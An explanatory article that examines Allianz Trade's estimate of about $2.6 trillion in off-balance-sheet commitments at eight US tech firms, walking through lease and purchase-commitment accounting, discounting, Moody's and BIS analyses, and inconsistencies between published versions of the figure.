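# How Allianz Trade counted $2.6 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight US tech firms

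## Why can a signed data-center contract stay off the balance sheet?

An off-balance-sheet commitment is a signed obligation to pay in future that accounting rules do not yet record as a liability. Large technology companies have taken on many of these to secure data centers, the buildings that house the servers behind AI and other online services, and the chips and electricity that go into them. In September 2026 Allianz Trade, which insures businesses against customers who fail to pay, put the total at about $2.6 trillion for eight US tech firms. These commitments stay off the balance sheet mainly because US accounting rules tie most liabilities to what a company has already received, and the contracts are for things that have yet to arrive.

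### What a balance sheet records

A balance sheet lists what a company has and what it owes on a given date. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the US accounting rules, defines the terms in its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2021). An asset is a present right to an economic benefit, and a liability is a present obligation to transfer one. Equity, the owners' share, is assets minus liabilities. If a company borrows $1 billion, its cash and its debt each rise by $1 billion, and its equity doesn't change.

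Under FASB's framework, a liability must be a present obligation. An event that a company expects in the future creates no obligation today, even if the event is virtually certain. For example, a firm that intends to buy servers next year does not yet have the servers or owe money for them.

A court will enforce a signed contract, but the contract can stay off the balance sheet if it is executory, meaning that both sides still have to carry it out. Deloitte's *2.2 Scope* takes a definition from the international accounting rules that covers contracts where neither party has performed, or where both have partly performed to an equal extent. On the day a company signs for an unbuilt data center, it owes rent and the landlord owes a building. If the price is fair, the two promises are worth about the same. Recording both would increase assets and liabilities by equal amounts and leave equity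 unchanged, so by convention accountants record neither.

That makes sense for measuring equity, but it is less helpful to a lender, who wants to know how much cash the company has promised to others and can't collect on a half-built data center as easily as on cash. Credit analysts therefore tend to add some commitments back.

The convention works poorly when a deal goes bad before delivery. Suppose data-center rents halve after the tenant has signed. Under FASB's framework, a contract to pay more than an asset is worth may create a liability before the asset arrives, but in practice the accounts may show nothing. Deloitte finds that, outside a few categories such as orders for inventory, no authoritative US guidance supports recording a liability for such a loss, and that doing so is generally inappropriate. A task force considered the question but could not agree. For leases, FASB referred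 companies to its general rules on uncertain losses without settling when those rules apply.

### One lease, from signing to handover

The US rules for leases are known as ASC 842. In a hypothetical but typical case, a company agrees in 2026 to rent a data center that is still under construction, with handover in 2028. The rent is $100 million a year for 15 years, so the company has committed to pay $1.5 billion.

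Deloitte's *8.4 Recognition and Measurement* explains that a company does not record a lease on its balance sheet until the lease commences, but must disclose information about uncommenced leases that create significant rights and obligations. So the $1.5 billion goes into a footnote, usually as part of one combined figure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*, quoted two such footnotes from Alphabet, which put future payments on uncommenced leases at $23.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $42.6 billion in the third. None of that increase of almost $19 billion was in Alphabet's recorded liabilities. Alphabet expected the leases to start between 2025 and 2031 and to run for between one and 25 years.

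For accounting purposes, a lease commences on the day the landlord makes the building available for the tenant's use, regardless of when rent starts or what "commencement date" is written into the contract. Deloitte gives the example of a shop whose lease officially begins on June 30, but whose landlord lets the retailer in on March 1 to fit out the space. The accounting treats March 1 as the start of the lease. By the same logic, a tech company that gets control of a finished hall to install its servers has a lease liability from that day, even if rent starts months later.

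According to EY (2024), the tenant has a financial obligation to pay for its right to use the asset once the lease commences. By then the landlord has done its main part, so its remaining duties no longer fully offset the tenant's obligation to pay.

The company then records the lease liability at present value, which is what the future payments are worth today after discounting at an interest rate. It uses the rate built into the lease if it can readily work that out, and otherwise the rate at which it could itself borrow. With payments at the end of each year and a rate of 5 percent, the invented lease comes to

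$100 million × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵) / 0.05 ≈ $1.04 billion.

The $1.5 billion in the footnote therefore becomes a liability of $1.04 billion, so adding up footnotes gives a higher total than the liabilities companies will record. The company also records a right-of-use asset of about the same size. These rules apply to both operating leases, which are closer to ordinary renting, and finance leases, which are closer to buying on credit. Only leases of a year or less can stay off the balance sheet.

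Some of the exposure can stay off the balance sheet even after handover. AI chips last perhaps four to six years, so tenants now ask for shorter leases with options to renew, and landlords want protection in case the tenant leaves. One such protection is a residual value guarantee, under which a tenant that leaves must pay the difference if the building is then worth less than an agreed amount. According to Lichtenberg, reporting on research by the rating agency Moody's, a company counts the renewal years in its liability only if renewal is "reasonably certain", meaning more than 70 percent likely. It counts the expected payout on the guarantee only if the lease will probably end without renewal. A company that thinks renewal is likely but not reasonably certain can therefore leave out both. Meta disclosed data-center leases starting in 2029 with an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion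 and a guarantee with a $28 billion threshold. It judged that a payout was not probable and recorded no liability for the guarantee.

### An order for chips

A chip order follows a shorter path. It begins as a purchase commitment, which is a binding order for goods or services not yet delivered. The buyer records no liability at this stage, but it records any deposit it has paid as an asset. When the chips arrive, the buyer adds them to its balance sheet as equipment and records the unpaid bill as an account payable, which it normally settles within weeks or months.

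So a chip order may appear in the footnotes for a year or two and then only briefly as a liability. A data-center lease spends a few years in the footnotes and then a decade or more on the balance sheet. The chip order becomes long-term debt only if the buyer borrows to pay for the chips.

### Hidden from the debt total, but not secret

US-listed companies publish a quarterly report, the 10-Q, and a longer annual one, the 10-K. The notes to the financial statements, generally the note on leases, disclose leases that have been signed but have not yet started.

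Purchase commitments are harder to track because the disclosure rule for them is narrow. According to KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025), the specific disclosures for purchase obligations apply only if the buyer cannot cancel freely, more than a year remains, and the contract formed part of the financing of the facilities that will supply the goods. An ordinary order for chips, paid for in cash and due within twelve months, fails at least two of these tests. Much of the information on purchases comes instead from management's discussion and analysis, the part of the annual report where executives describe the cash the company will need. In 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted a rule requiring companies to discuss off-balance-sheet arrangements likely to have a material effect on their finances, according to FindLaw's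 *SEC Issues Final Rule Regarding Disclosure of Off-Balance Sheet Arrangements*. The SEC later folded this into a broader duty to discuss material cash requirements, which leaves companies more freedom over the format.

Microsoft still publishes a full table. The amounts below come from its annual report for the year to June 2026, and the last column is based on the accounting rules described above.

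| Payments due after June 30, 2026 | Amount | On the balance sheet at that date? |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment of long-term debt | $46.1 billion | Yes |
| Interest on that debt | $25.6 billion | Only interest already accrued |
| Construction commitments | $34.6 billion | Not until the work is done |
| Leases, including interest | $443.5 billion | Partly |
| Purchase commitments | $194.1 billion | Not until delivery |
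| Total | $743.8 billion | |

The lease line seems to include both leases that have started and leases that have not. BTW Media, citing the same filing, reported that $329.1 billion of Microsoft's leases, mostly for data centers, had not started, which would leave roughly $114 billion of payments on leases already running.

Long-term debt is about $46 billion, while the table shows sixteen times as much. Nobody has concealed the difference. David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at Moody's, told Lichtenberg that the companies had not "avoided a liability through structuring" and described the uncommenced leases as "yet to be on the balance sheet". His point is fair for leases, but it doesn't help much with comparing companies, because an outsider has to collect the figures from different notes, with different cut-offs and different descriptions of what they include.

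### Why tech firms turned to these arrangements

Of the $743.8 billion in Microsoft's table, $241.9 billion falls due in the year to June 2027, more than the $182.9 billion in cash that its operations brought in the year before. Microsoft also held $76.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it expects its resources to be sufficient.

Big technology firms used to pay for most of their investment with cash from their businesses. In January 2026, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution that serves the world's central banks, found that AI investment had outgrown this cash and that firms were turning to debt. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a March note by BIS economists Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov, examines the forms of borrowing used by hyperscalers. These are companies that run very large cloud data centers,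 and the note covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Bonds were the main source of finance, with more than $100 billion issued in 2025.

The note describes a second route besides bonds, in which investors set up a separate company, often a joint venture, to build or buy a data center. They put in some equity, and the new company borrows the rest from private credit funds, insurers and other institutions. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake, signs a long lease or promises to buy computing capacity, and may add guarantees. The new company uses the hyperscaler's payments to service its debt. The hyperscaler thus pays yearly costs instead of a large sum upfront, and most of the borrowing stays on another company's balance sheet. The BIS economists call this "shadow borrowing" because the obligations are economically similar to debt.

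This is compatible with Gonzales, because the two concern different obligations. The separate company's loans may never appear among the hyperscaler's debts, but the hyperscaler's own lease will appear among its liabilities once the building is ready, whoever owns the building and however the owner raised the money. An uncommenced lease also doesn't imply that a special vehicle is behind it. Microsoft had hundreds of billions of dollars in leases that had not yet started, but stated that it had no arrangements with unconsolidated entities (companies outside its own accounts) that were reasonably likely to have a material effect on its liquidity.

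### Ratings, spreads and credit default swaps

These commitments can make a company a riskier borrower whether or not they appear on its balance sheet. Lenders have a few standard ways of expressing that risk.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay in full and on time, and of how much lenders would lose if it did not. Moody's ratings run from safest to worst: Aaa, Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B, Caa, Ca, C. Ratings from Aa down to Caa also carry a number from 1 (strongest) to 3 (weakest), so a company falling from A1 would go to A2, then A3, then Baa1. Each step on this 21-rating scale is called a notch. Ratings of Baa3 and above count as investment grade. Below that, many insurers and funds face limits on what they can hold, and borrowing tends to cost significantly more. An agency can adjust the debt a company reports on its balance sheet. Moody's said in its research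 on data-center leases that it may add to its own measure of a company's debt if it expects the cash to go out.

Lenders express the same judgment through the credit spread, the extra yearly yield they demand over a safe bond. Spreads are measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a US government bond yields 4 percent and a company's bond of the same length yields 4.8 percent, the spread is 80 basis points. Spreads move daily, while ratings change occasionally, after a committee has met.

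A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract that insures against a borrower's default. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. At a price of 100 basis points, protection on $10 million of bonds costs $100,000 a year. The price roughly equals the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of their money that lenders would lose. If they would lose 60 percent, a price of 60 basis points implies a default chance of about 1 percent a year. The true chance is usually lower because the price also compensates sellers for bearing the risk.

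Prices of credit default swaps (CDS) on the hyperscalers rose as they borrowed more, and BIS found that the increase was larger for those with lower credit ratings. BIS attributed the rise partly to doubts about whether the projects would pay off and partly to the volume of new debt that investors had to absorb.

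## What did Allianz publish, and what does the $2.6 trillion cover?

The $2.6 trillion figure comes from Allianz's *The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt*, a September 10, 2026 study of bond prices. Ludovic Subran, Alexander Hirt, Ziqi Ye and Maximilian Bong-Maurer wrote it at Allianz Investment Management, the part of the German insurance group that invests its money. They wanted to know whether lenders to big US tech firms earn enough for the risk they take.

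If the investment in AI pays off, shareholders collect the profits while bondholders get only the agreed interest, but if it fails, bondholders can lose part of what they lent. Allianz put bondholders' compensation at under 1 percent a year on five-year bonds and around 2 percent on ten-year bonds. Those figures make sense only as credit spreads, the extra yield over government bonds, since US government bonds alone pay more than 1 percent. Someone holding $1 million of the five-year bonds would therefore earn less than $10,000 a year more than on government bonds.

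To test whether that is enough, the authors put data from company filings and share prices into three structural credit models, which estimate default risk from a company's debt, market value and volatility. With reported debt alone, the models' estimates agreed with market prices and ratings for most of the firms. Adding the off-balance-sheet commitments raised the debt burden by nearly 150 percent on average and lowered the implied credit quality.

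The count of commitments was thus an input to a pricing exercise, not an audit, which would have listed each firm's contracts with a cut-off date and a valuation method. The authors' summary gives only percentages, with no dollar total for the commitments. The $2.6 trillion figure became prominent through the press releases.

### A bond study released by credit insurers

Allianz Trade, the group's credit insurance business, published the same summary under a slightly different title, *The (A)Iceberg Beneath* (2026). The business insures suppliers that sell on credit. For example, a parts maker might ship $1 million of goods and give the buyer 60 days to pay. If the buyer goes bankrupt before paying, Allianz Trade covers most of the invoice.

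Such an insurer has to judge the finances of many buyers to set its prices, and Allianz Trade also forecasts business failures. Its *Global insolvencies* predicted that failures would rise 6 percent in 2025 and 5 percent in 2026, and listed a possible burst of the AI boom among the risks. In *The AI boom* (2026), published in February, the insurer questioned whether current investments match realistic demand.

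Two press releases followed on September 11. ACREDIA, a credit insurer in Vienna, issued the Austrian one, *KI-Ausbau lässt verdeckte Verpflichtungen ...* (ACREDIA and Allianz Trade, 2026), which described the work as a joint study by the two insurers. Allianz Trade issued the German one, *KI-Boom auf Pump* (roughly, "AI boom on credit").

Allianz Trade sells insurance against unpaid bills, so it has a commercial reason to publicize credit risk. But both releases describe the main danger as falling bond prices, and neither predicts a wave of defaults. If lenders demand higher spreads, existing bonds lose market value even if the companies keep paying.

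### The firms and the headline numbers

The study covers five hyperscalers (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). It also covers Apple, which mainly sells devices; Nvidia, which designs most of the chips the hyperscalers buy; and SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company.

According to ACREDIA and Allianz Trade, the eight firms' off-balance-sheet commitments rose within a year from $573 billion to about $2.6 trillion, or about 4.5 times as much. Their long-term debt rose by 86 percent over the same period. Allianz dated the rise in debt to the 12 months to mid-2026, so the two totals for commitments are probably from mid-2025 and mid-2026.

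Company filings make this surprising jump easier to believe. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft alone had $329.1 billion of leases that had not started and $194.1 billion of purchase commitments. Their sum, $523 billion, is almost as much as Allianz's total for the whole group a year earlier. It is less clear how much of the growth reflects new contracts, because Allianz doesn't say in the Austrian release whether it counted the same kinds of contract in both years. A wider definition in 2026 would exaggerate the increase.

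### Which contracts went in

Each published version describes the contents of the $2.6 trillion in a few words, and the descriptions differ. The fullest is in Analist.nl's September 14 Dutch article, *Verborgen AI-schuldenberg vergroot risico voor Nederlands pensioengeld*, which quotes Johan Geeroms, a risk underwriting director at Allianz Trade.

| Version | Commitments | Firms | Contracts named |
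|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz, web page | More than $1 trillion | Eight | Data-center leases not yet commenced; long-term AI computing and power agreements |
| Allianz Trade, web page | No dollar total | Eight | Leases |
| ACREDIA and Allianz Trade, Austrian release | $573 billion to about $2.6 trillion | Eight | Data centers, energy, AI infrastructure, supplies |
| Allianz Trade, German release | $2.6 trillion | Eight | Data centers, among others |
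| Analist.nl, Dutch article | $573 billion to almost $2.6 trillion | Five | Data-center leases not yet commenced; long-term purchase contracts; chips, cloud infrastructure and energy |

Every detailed version mentions data centers and electricity. The Austrian release and the Dutch article also include goods on order. Michael Kolb, ACREDIA's chief executive, said long-term contracts for data centers, energy and supplies can gradually become actual liabilities. Geeroms described chips, cloud infrastructure, energy contracts and data centers that will become available only between 2027 and 2031. That timing matches the Allianz web page, where the leases become recorded debt on a fixed schedule through 2031.

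So the total probably combines leases not yet commenced, purchase commitments, capacity commitments and power agreements. None of these descriptions gives an amount for any of the four. They also omit two items that could matter: construction contracts, of which Microsoft alone had $34.6 billion, and guarantees, such as Meta's promise to cover a shortfall in the value of its leased buildings.

It is also slightly unclear whether the $2.6 trillion covers only unrecorded obligations. The Austrian release describes the commitments as only partly visible in published balance sheets, and the Dutch article describes them as often not yet recorded as debt. A strict count of off-balance-sheet commitments would exclude anything a company had already recorded. The wording may just be loose, perhaps because the writer was thinking of the footnotes, but the total could include some recorded leases.

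### Five firms or eight?

The Austrian release attributes the $2.6 trillion to eight firms. Analist.nl attributes almost the same sum to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The average is $325 billion per firm if the total covers eight firms, and $520 billion if it covers five.

The Dutch article gives the sum as almost 2,600 *miljard*, or 2,600 billion, so translation is not the problem. Mistakes are common with the German *Billion*, which is an English trillion.

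Both versions could be right if Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX add so little that the total rounds to the same number. The other five firms alone can reach $2.6 trillion. According to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026), Moody's put their AI-related off-balance-sheet obligations at about $2.8 trillion in September 2026, up from $350 billion in 2023. That count includes guarantees as well as leases and purchase commitments.

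The previous year's figure makes the rounding explanation hard to accept. The Austrian release gives $573 billion for eight firms, and the Dutch article gives the same total for five. Both totals can be correct only if Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX together had less than about $1 billion of commitments in mid-2025.

That is very unlikely if the count includes ordinary supply orders. Apple and Nvidia both rely on outside manufacturers and order well ahead of delivery. KBRA (2026), a US rating agency, included Nvidia in an August report on AI infrastructure commitments and listed manufacturing and supply arrangements among the contracts it examined. SpaceX is harder to judge because it was still a private company in mid-2025 and published no quarterly reports.

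The two versions therefore almost certainly describe the same count. Either one gives the wrong number of firms, or Allianz looked at all eight and recorded almost nothing for three. That could happen if it counted only data-center leases and large AI contracts, which are concentrated among the hyperscalers. Both descriptions would then be defensible, although "eight firms" would mislead readers about who owes the money.

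The five-firm version seems more likely to be right about which companies hold the commitments. The Dutch article names five companies for the commitments and, further down, all eight for the 86 percent rise in debt. A writer is unlikely to make that distinction by accident, but someone writing a short press release could easily drop it and apply "the eight firms" to everything. The five also run the largest cloud data centers, so they have the most reason to sign such contracts.

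This is far from certain. The Austrian release came from one of the insurers that presented the study as their own, and it clearly gives the number as eight. The Dutch article also contains at least one careless error, presenting the compensation of under 1 percent on five-year bonds as the whole return. The safest description is that the study counted about $2.6 trillion for a panel of eight firms, and that five of them account for most or all of that amount.

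### Why Allianz's web page has "more than $1 trillion"

In the explanatory text below the summary on its web page, Allianz writes that the eight companies "have signed more than $1 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments". This is consistent with the $2.6 trillion in the releases, but few people who had that figure would describe it as "more than $1 trillion".

A figure close to $1 trillion would be much too low for everything the firms had signed by mid-2026. Microsoft's uncommenced leases and purchase commitments equal more than half of that, which would leave less than $500 billion for the other seven companies. The phrase must therefore refer to a loose lower bound, an older figure or a total for fewer kinds of contract.

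"More than $1 trillion" could plausibly be an older figure. If the commitments grew at a steady rate from $573 billion in mid-2025 to $2.6 trillion in mid-2026, they would have passed $1 trillion in about November 2025, so a writer using filings from the end of that year could reasonably have arrived at that figure. Higher numbers were circulating by July 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on a study by the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei that put the hidden debt of US tech giants at $1.65 trillion. However, the rest of the Allianz page uses data from mid-2026, which weakens this explanation.

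The web page's figure could also cover fewer kinds of contract. Fortune (2026) reported in February that, according to Moody's, the five hyperscalers had $662 billion of data-center leases not yet commenced at the end of 2025. Microsoft's alone reached $329.1 billion by June, so the leases of all eight firms could well have passed $1 trillion by then. The page doesn't mention chip orders, which could account for part of the gap. But it describes leases and agreements for computing or power as most of the commitments, so the figure must include something else too.

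Discounting would explain only part of the difference. It cut the value of the hypothetical 15-year lease in the previous section by about 31 percent. The same reduction would turn $2.6 trillion into about $1.8 trillion.

Another detail on the page supports a narrower count. Its summary gives the average effect of all off-balance-sheet debt as nearly 150 percent, and elsewhere equates "recognizing leases" with 150 percent of debt. Either the authors used "leases" as shorthand for every commitment, or they added only leases to the models. If they added only leases, the $2.6 trillion in the press releases would include more types of commitments than the total behind the 150 percent.

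The better figure for the sum of all commitments in mid-2026 is $2.6 trillion. It comes with a starting value and a period, and the Austrian and Dutch versions agree on both amounts. Their agreement is weak support by itself because both versions trace back to Allianz. Moody's, a separate organization, reached a similar total for five of the same companies, which is stronger evidence.

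## Which data-center leases count, and at what value?

Leases are the easiest part of the $2.6 trillion to check, because most of the big tenants publish a single dollar figure for leases they have signed but not yet started. In mid-2026 these figures came to about $953 billion for Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Alphabet, a little over a third of Allianz's total even without Amazon. The $953 billion is an undiscounted sum of payments spread over decades, so it is worth considerably less as debt.

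### What the companies include

A company adds up the payments it must make over the non-cancelable part of each lease. In its second-quarter report, Alphabet (2026) put its total at $85.2 billion, for leases that start between 2026 and 2031 and run for one to 26 years. The range is wide partly because these totals cover more than new data centers. Meta's figure, for example, includes colocation (space in a building shared with other tenants) and some network infrastructure.

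Companies leave renewal options out of a lease's value unless they are reasonably certain to use them. Hut 8, a data-center developer, has a lease with a base value of about $7.0 billion that could reach $17.7 billion if the tenant uses its renewal options, according to Hudson Labs' *Oracle Has $260B of Data Center Leases Off Its Balance Sheet*. A tenant that is not reasonably certain to renew would report only the $7.0 billion.

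Options to buy also count when the company is reasonably certain to use them. The $42.6 billion that Alphabet reported in the third quarter of 2025 included one such option, so the figure was not all rent.

The companies also differ in which leases they include in their main figures. Microsoft includes some arrangements that still depend on contractual conditions, and doesn't say how much they are worth. Alphabet's $85.2 billion leaves out a non-cancellable short-term lease of about $5.8 billion, signed in June 2026, which it discloses separately. The sum of the main figures therefore includes some Microsoft contracts that may never take effect and omits Alphabet's $5.8 billion lease.

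### The figures for mid-2026

The table uses the companies' own disclosures. Hudson Labs reproduces Oracle's wording, and BTW Media reported Meta's figures.

| Company | Date | Leases not yet commenced | Start dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | June 30, 2026 | $329.1 billion | July 2026 to June 2033 | 1 to 20 years |
| Meta | June 30, 2026 | $279.0 billion | 2026 to 2036 | Over 1 year to 30 years |
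| Oracle | May 31, 2026 | $260 billion | June 2026 to May 2029 | 15 to 19 years |
| Alphabet | June 30, 2026 | $85.2 billion | 2026 to 2031 | 1 to 26 years |

Amazon is missing from the $953 billion total because the available figure for it doesn't separate leases from other commitments. *Big Tech Off-Balance Sheet Concerns*, a post from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, put Amazon's commitments of all kinds at $650 billion. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), a November explainer on the site Second Order, did include Amazon's leases and put the total for all five hyperscalers at about $1.3 trillion. Some of the difference must come from contracts signed after June, since Meta alone took on about $68 billion of data-center leases in July.

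Microsoft (2025) reported $92.7 billion at the end of June 2025, so its total rose by $236.4 billion in one fiscal year, to more than three and a half times its previous level. BTW Media pointed out that this increase doesn't equal the value of new contracts, because a lease drops out of the total when it starts. Microsoft added about $29 billion of lease assets to its balance sheet during the year, so it probably signed more than $236 billion of new leases.

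Meta's uncommenced leases grew even faster. The data site OpenCapital lists them at $52.6 billion in mid-2025. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) gave $182.9 billion for the end of March 2026, and the total then rose by $96 billion in three months. Oracle's increase came earlier. Calcbench's *Off-Balance Sheet Liabilities* (2025), published in November 2025, put Oracle's lease commitments at $99.8 billion, and by the end of that month they were $248 billion.

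The combined uncommenced leases of Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, reported under the same heading in their accounts, grew 4.1-fold, from $169 billion in mid-2025 to $693 billion in mid-2026. At least for leases, new contracts can therefore explain growth of roughly the size Allianz found, which makes it less likely that a wider definition explains most of the 4.5-fold rise in its total.

The start dates fit Allianz's description less well. It says the leases turn into recognized debt "on a fixed schedule through 2031". That matches Alphabet, but Microsoft's leases start as late as 2033 and Meta's as late as 2036. Microsoft's filings a year earlier gave fiscal 2031 as the last start date, so Allianz may have used older filings, or it may have meant that most of the leases start by 2031. "Fixed" is also too strong, because construction projects often run late.

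### Moody's count at the end of 2025

In February 2026, Gonzales and Drake published the most detailed study of these leases, *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*. It added up future lease payments for the five hyperscalers that Moody's rates: Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle. The total was $969 billion at the end of 2025. Leases already running made up $307 billion of that ($202 billion for operating leases and $105 billion for finance leases). The remaining $662 billion was for leases that had not commenced, up from $231 billion a year earlier.

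The $662 billion equaled 113 percent of the five companies' adjusted debt, which implies adjusted debt of about $586 billion. Moody's already includes leases that have started in adjusted debt, so the 113 percent covers only leases that haven't. The percentage is slightly misleading as a forecast because the $662 billion is a sum of undiscounted future payments, while the leases already in adjusted debt are at present value. Gonzales and Drake acknowledged in an endnote that the eventual addition to debt would probably be a lower percentage.

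Allianz says the leases will become recognized debt, but that is true only if lease liabilities count as debt, as they do for Moody's. In June 2026 Microsoft had $88.5 billion of lease liabilities on its balance sheet, none of it in the line for long-term debt. A reader who looks only at that line will miss Microsoft's leases even after they start.

Gonzales and Drake expected the companies' adjusted debt and lease payments to rise substantially. They thought higher earnings would offset some of the increase, but considered the growth and profitability of the AI market very uncertain. If that market weakens, a company can't sell a leased building or borrow against it.

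The burden also falls unevenly. In February, Moody's rated Microsoft Aaa, its top rating, and Oracle Baa2, only two notches above speculative grade. Oracle has the least room for more debt but accounts for more than a quarter of the $953 billion, so a total for all the firms gives little idea of how much risk the leases pose.

### Why $15 billion of rent is worth $9.4 billion

The main objection to adding these leases to debt is that the disclosed totals are undiscounted, whereas recorded lease liabilities are at present value. In the disclosed totals, a dollar due in 2045 counts the same as a dollar due next year.

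Suppose a company signs a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year, with the first payment three years from now. It will pay $15 billion in total. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the payments are worth

$1 billion × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵) / 0.05 × 1.05⁻² ≈ $9.4 billion

today. The first part of the formula gives the value one year before the first payment, about $10.4 billion. The last factor discounts that amount by two more years to the present.

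If the landlord hands over the building in two years, the company will record a liability of about $10.4 billion then, so that is the right number for predicting its future balance sheet. The $9.4 billion value is better for comparing the lease with the company's current debt. The $15 billion figure overstates the lease for both purposes.

The same lease is worth about $10.3 billion today at an interest rate of 4 percent, and about $8.6 billion at 6 percent.

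Microsoft's recorded leases show how discounting reduces the value of longer leases more. In June 2026, Microsoft owed $89.7 billion in payments on finance leases, which had an average of 13 years left, and recorded a liability of $66.6 billion, or 26 percent less. Its operating leases had an average of six years left, and their liability was 11 percent below the payments.

Discounting also makes leases comparable to bonds. A company that borrows $1 billion records about $1 billion of debt and leaves out the interest it will owe in later years, but undiscounted rent includes the equivalent of that interest. To treat the two alike without discounting, an analyst would have to add future interest to the bonds as well. For Microsoft, that would add $25.6 billion to $46.1 billion of long-term debt, an increase of more than half.

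Olga Usvyatsky, who writes about accounting on Substack, raised the objection against a chart in the *Wall Street Journal*. The chart showed recorded lease liabilities alongside $904 billion of uncommenced leases at several large tech companies. Usvyatsky, whose argument MBI Deep Dives quotes, noted that the present value of the leases already on the books was about 20 percent below their future payments. She applied the same discount to the $904 billion and got roughly $723 billion. She presented this as an illustration, since the actual liabilities will depend on when each lease starts, how long it lasts and what interest rates are at the time.

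MBI Deep Dives agreed with her but thought a 20 percent discount was too low. That figure comes from leases already under way, many of which have only a few years left, while many of the new data-center leases start in 2028 or 2029 and run for 15 to 20 years. This seems right, since the discount in the example above is 31 percent at handover and 37 percent today.

Discounts of 20 to 37 percent would reduce the four companies' $953 billion to between $600 billion and $760 billion, and Moody's 113 percent to between 71 and 90 percent. These ranges are rough because nobody outside the companies knows the payment schedule of each lease.

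Discounting doesn't change how much cash a company has to pay. If Oracle's revenue falls short in 2035, it will still owe that year's rent in full. A schedule of payments by year would be more useful than either total for judging whether a company can pay its bills, but most of the companies don't publish one for these leases.

### Did Allianz discount the leases?

Allianz does not say in its published summary whether it discounted the leases, or at what rate. The size of its total is a weak clue.

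The debt-market news service 9fin counted $2.7 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at seven companies (Allianz's eight without Apple). It included uncommenced leases and unconditional purchase and supply commitments, and it used Microsoft's undiscounted figure of $329.1 billion. If Allianz had started from similar data and discounted only the leases, its total should have been roughly $200 billion to $350 billion lower than 9fin's, but it was about $100 billion lower.

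Allianz probably added up the payments as the companies disclosed them, without discounting them. This is far from certain, because the two counts may cover different dates and contracts, which could mask the effect of discounting. Allianz may also have published an undiscounted total but used present values in its credit models. A structural credit model compares debt with the value of a company's assets today, so present values would be the natural input. If Allianz used undiscounted rents instead, it overstated lease debt, most of all for companies like Oracle whose leases are nearly all long.

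### Meta's $28 billion guarantee

Undiscounted totals overstate the value of leases, but leaving out renewals can understate it. The clearest example is a Louisiana data-center campus that Meta is developing with partners through a separate company.

The campus will cost an estimated $27 billion. Meta's leases there start in 2029 and initially last four years, but Meta can extend them to a total of 20. The rent for the first four years is about $12.3 billion, less than half the cost of construction. If Meta left after that, the owners might not find another tenant for such a large, specialized campus.

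A longer lease would solve the owners' problem, but it would outlast Meta's first set of chips. Renewing means deciding whether to buy new hardware, and Gonzales and Drake noted that companies would decide this many years from now, when their AI plans may be different.

Meta therefore gave the owners its residual value guarantee, which covers the first 16 years of operation. The $28 billion threshold declines over time. If it had fallen to $24 billion when Meta left and the campus was worth $14 billion, Meta would owe the $10 billion difference, provided the guarantee's other conditions were met. It would owe nothing if the campus were worth $24 billion or more. So the $28 billion is close to a worst case and not a sum that Meta expects to pay.

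Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee. Under US rules, a payout is not probable as long as Meta might well renew, so it doesn't have to record or update an estimate of one. It can also leave out the renewal rent, because renewal is not reasonably certain. Each judgment is reasonable by itself, but together they leave only the first four years' rent in the count, even though Meta will owe more rent if it stays and may owe a payout on the guarantee if it leaves.

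If the rent stayed the same for all 20 years, Meta would pay about $62 billion, five times what it reports. Adding the guarantee to that figure would double-count, since Meta would not pay both renewal rent and compensation for leaving over the same years. Gonzales and Drake said Moody's might add the likely renewal rent, the likely payout, or both to its measure of debt where it thought the reported liability was too low. They also accepted that a guarantee may be worth close to nothing before the tenant takes over the building.

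Accountants treat some other guarantees differently. Alphabet has promised to cover certain data-center payments if other companies default, with a maximum exposure of $43.8 billion in June 2026. Because these guarantees are not part of Alphabet's own leases, it records them at fair value, and they appeared on its balance sheet as a liability of $815 million, about 2 percent of the maximum. Sean (2026) reported in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* that the maximum had grown to $48.0 billion by the end of September, with another $27.7 billion promised.

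Allianz's count probably excludes guarantees of both kinds, since none of the published descriptions mentions them. Including them would add less than 3 percent to the $2.6 trillion, even at their maximum amounts of $28 billion for Meta and $43.8 billion for Alphabet. The missing renewal years could add much more, but the companies don't publish what those would cost.

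## Which purchase, computing and electricity contracts count, and are they debt?

Apart from leases, the $2.6 trillion probably consists mostly of orders for chips and other hardware, computing capacity bought from other cloud providers, and electricity. Alphabet has the largest known amount, $811 billion of purchase commitments and similar contracts in mid-2026, up from $72.5 billion a year earlier. Companies must pay under these contracts much as they must repay debt, but they usually get something useful in return and could often limit their losses by canceling or reselling.

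| Company | Amount, mid-2026 | What it covers | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $811.0 billion | Hardware, inventory, energy, content licenses | $200.7 billion within a year |
| Meta | $349.3 billion | Cloud capacity, servers, networks, data centers, consumer devices | $53.5 billion in the rest of 2026, $81.7 billion in 2027 |
| Microsoft | $194.1 billion | Purchase commitments | Not broken down here |
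| Amazon | About $650 billion | All commitments, including leases | About 60 percent after 2030 |

The Alphabet and Microsoft amounts come from the companies' own reports, and MBI Deep Dives compiled the other two from filings. Amazon's amount may include recorded debt, as Microsoft's $743.8 billion overall total does. MBI Deep Dives put that Microsoft total at about $502 billion, but that figure covers only the part due after June 2027.

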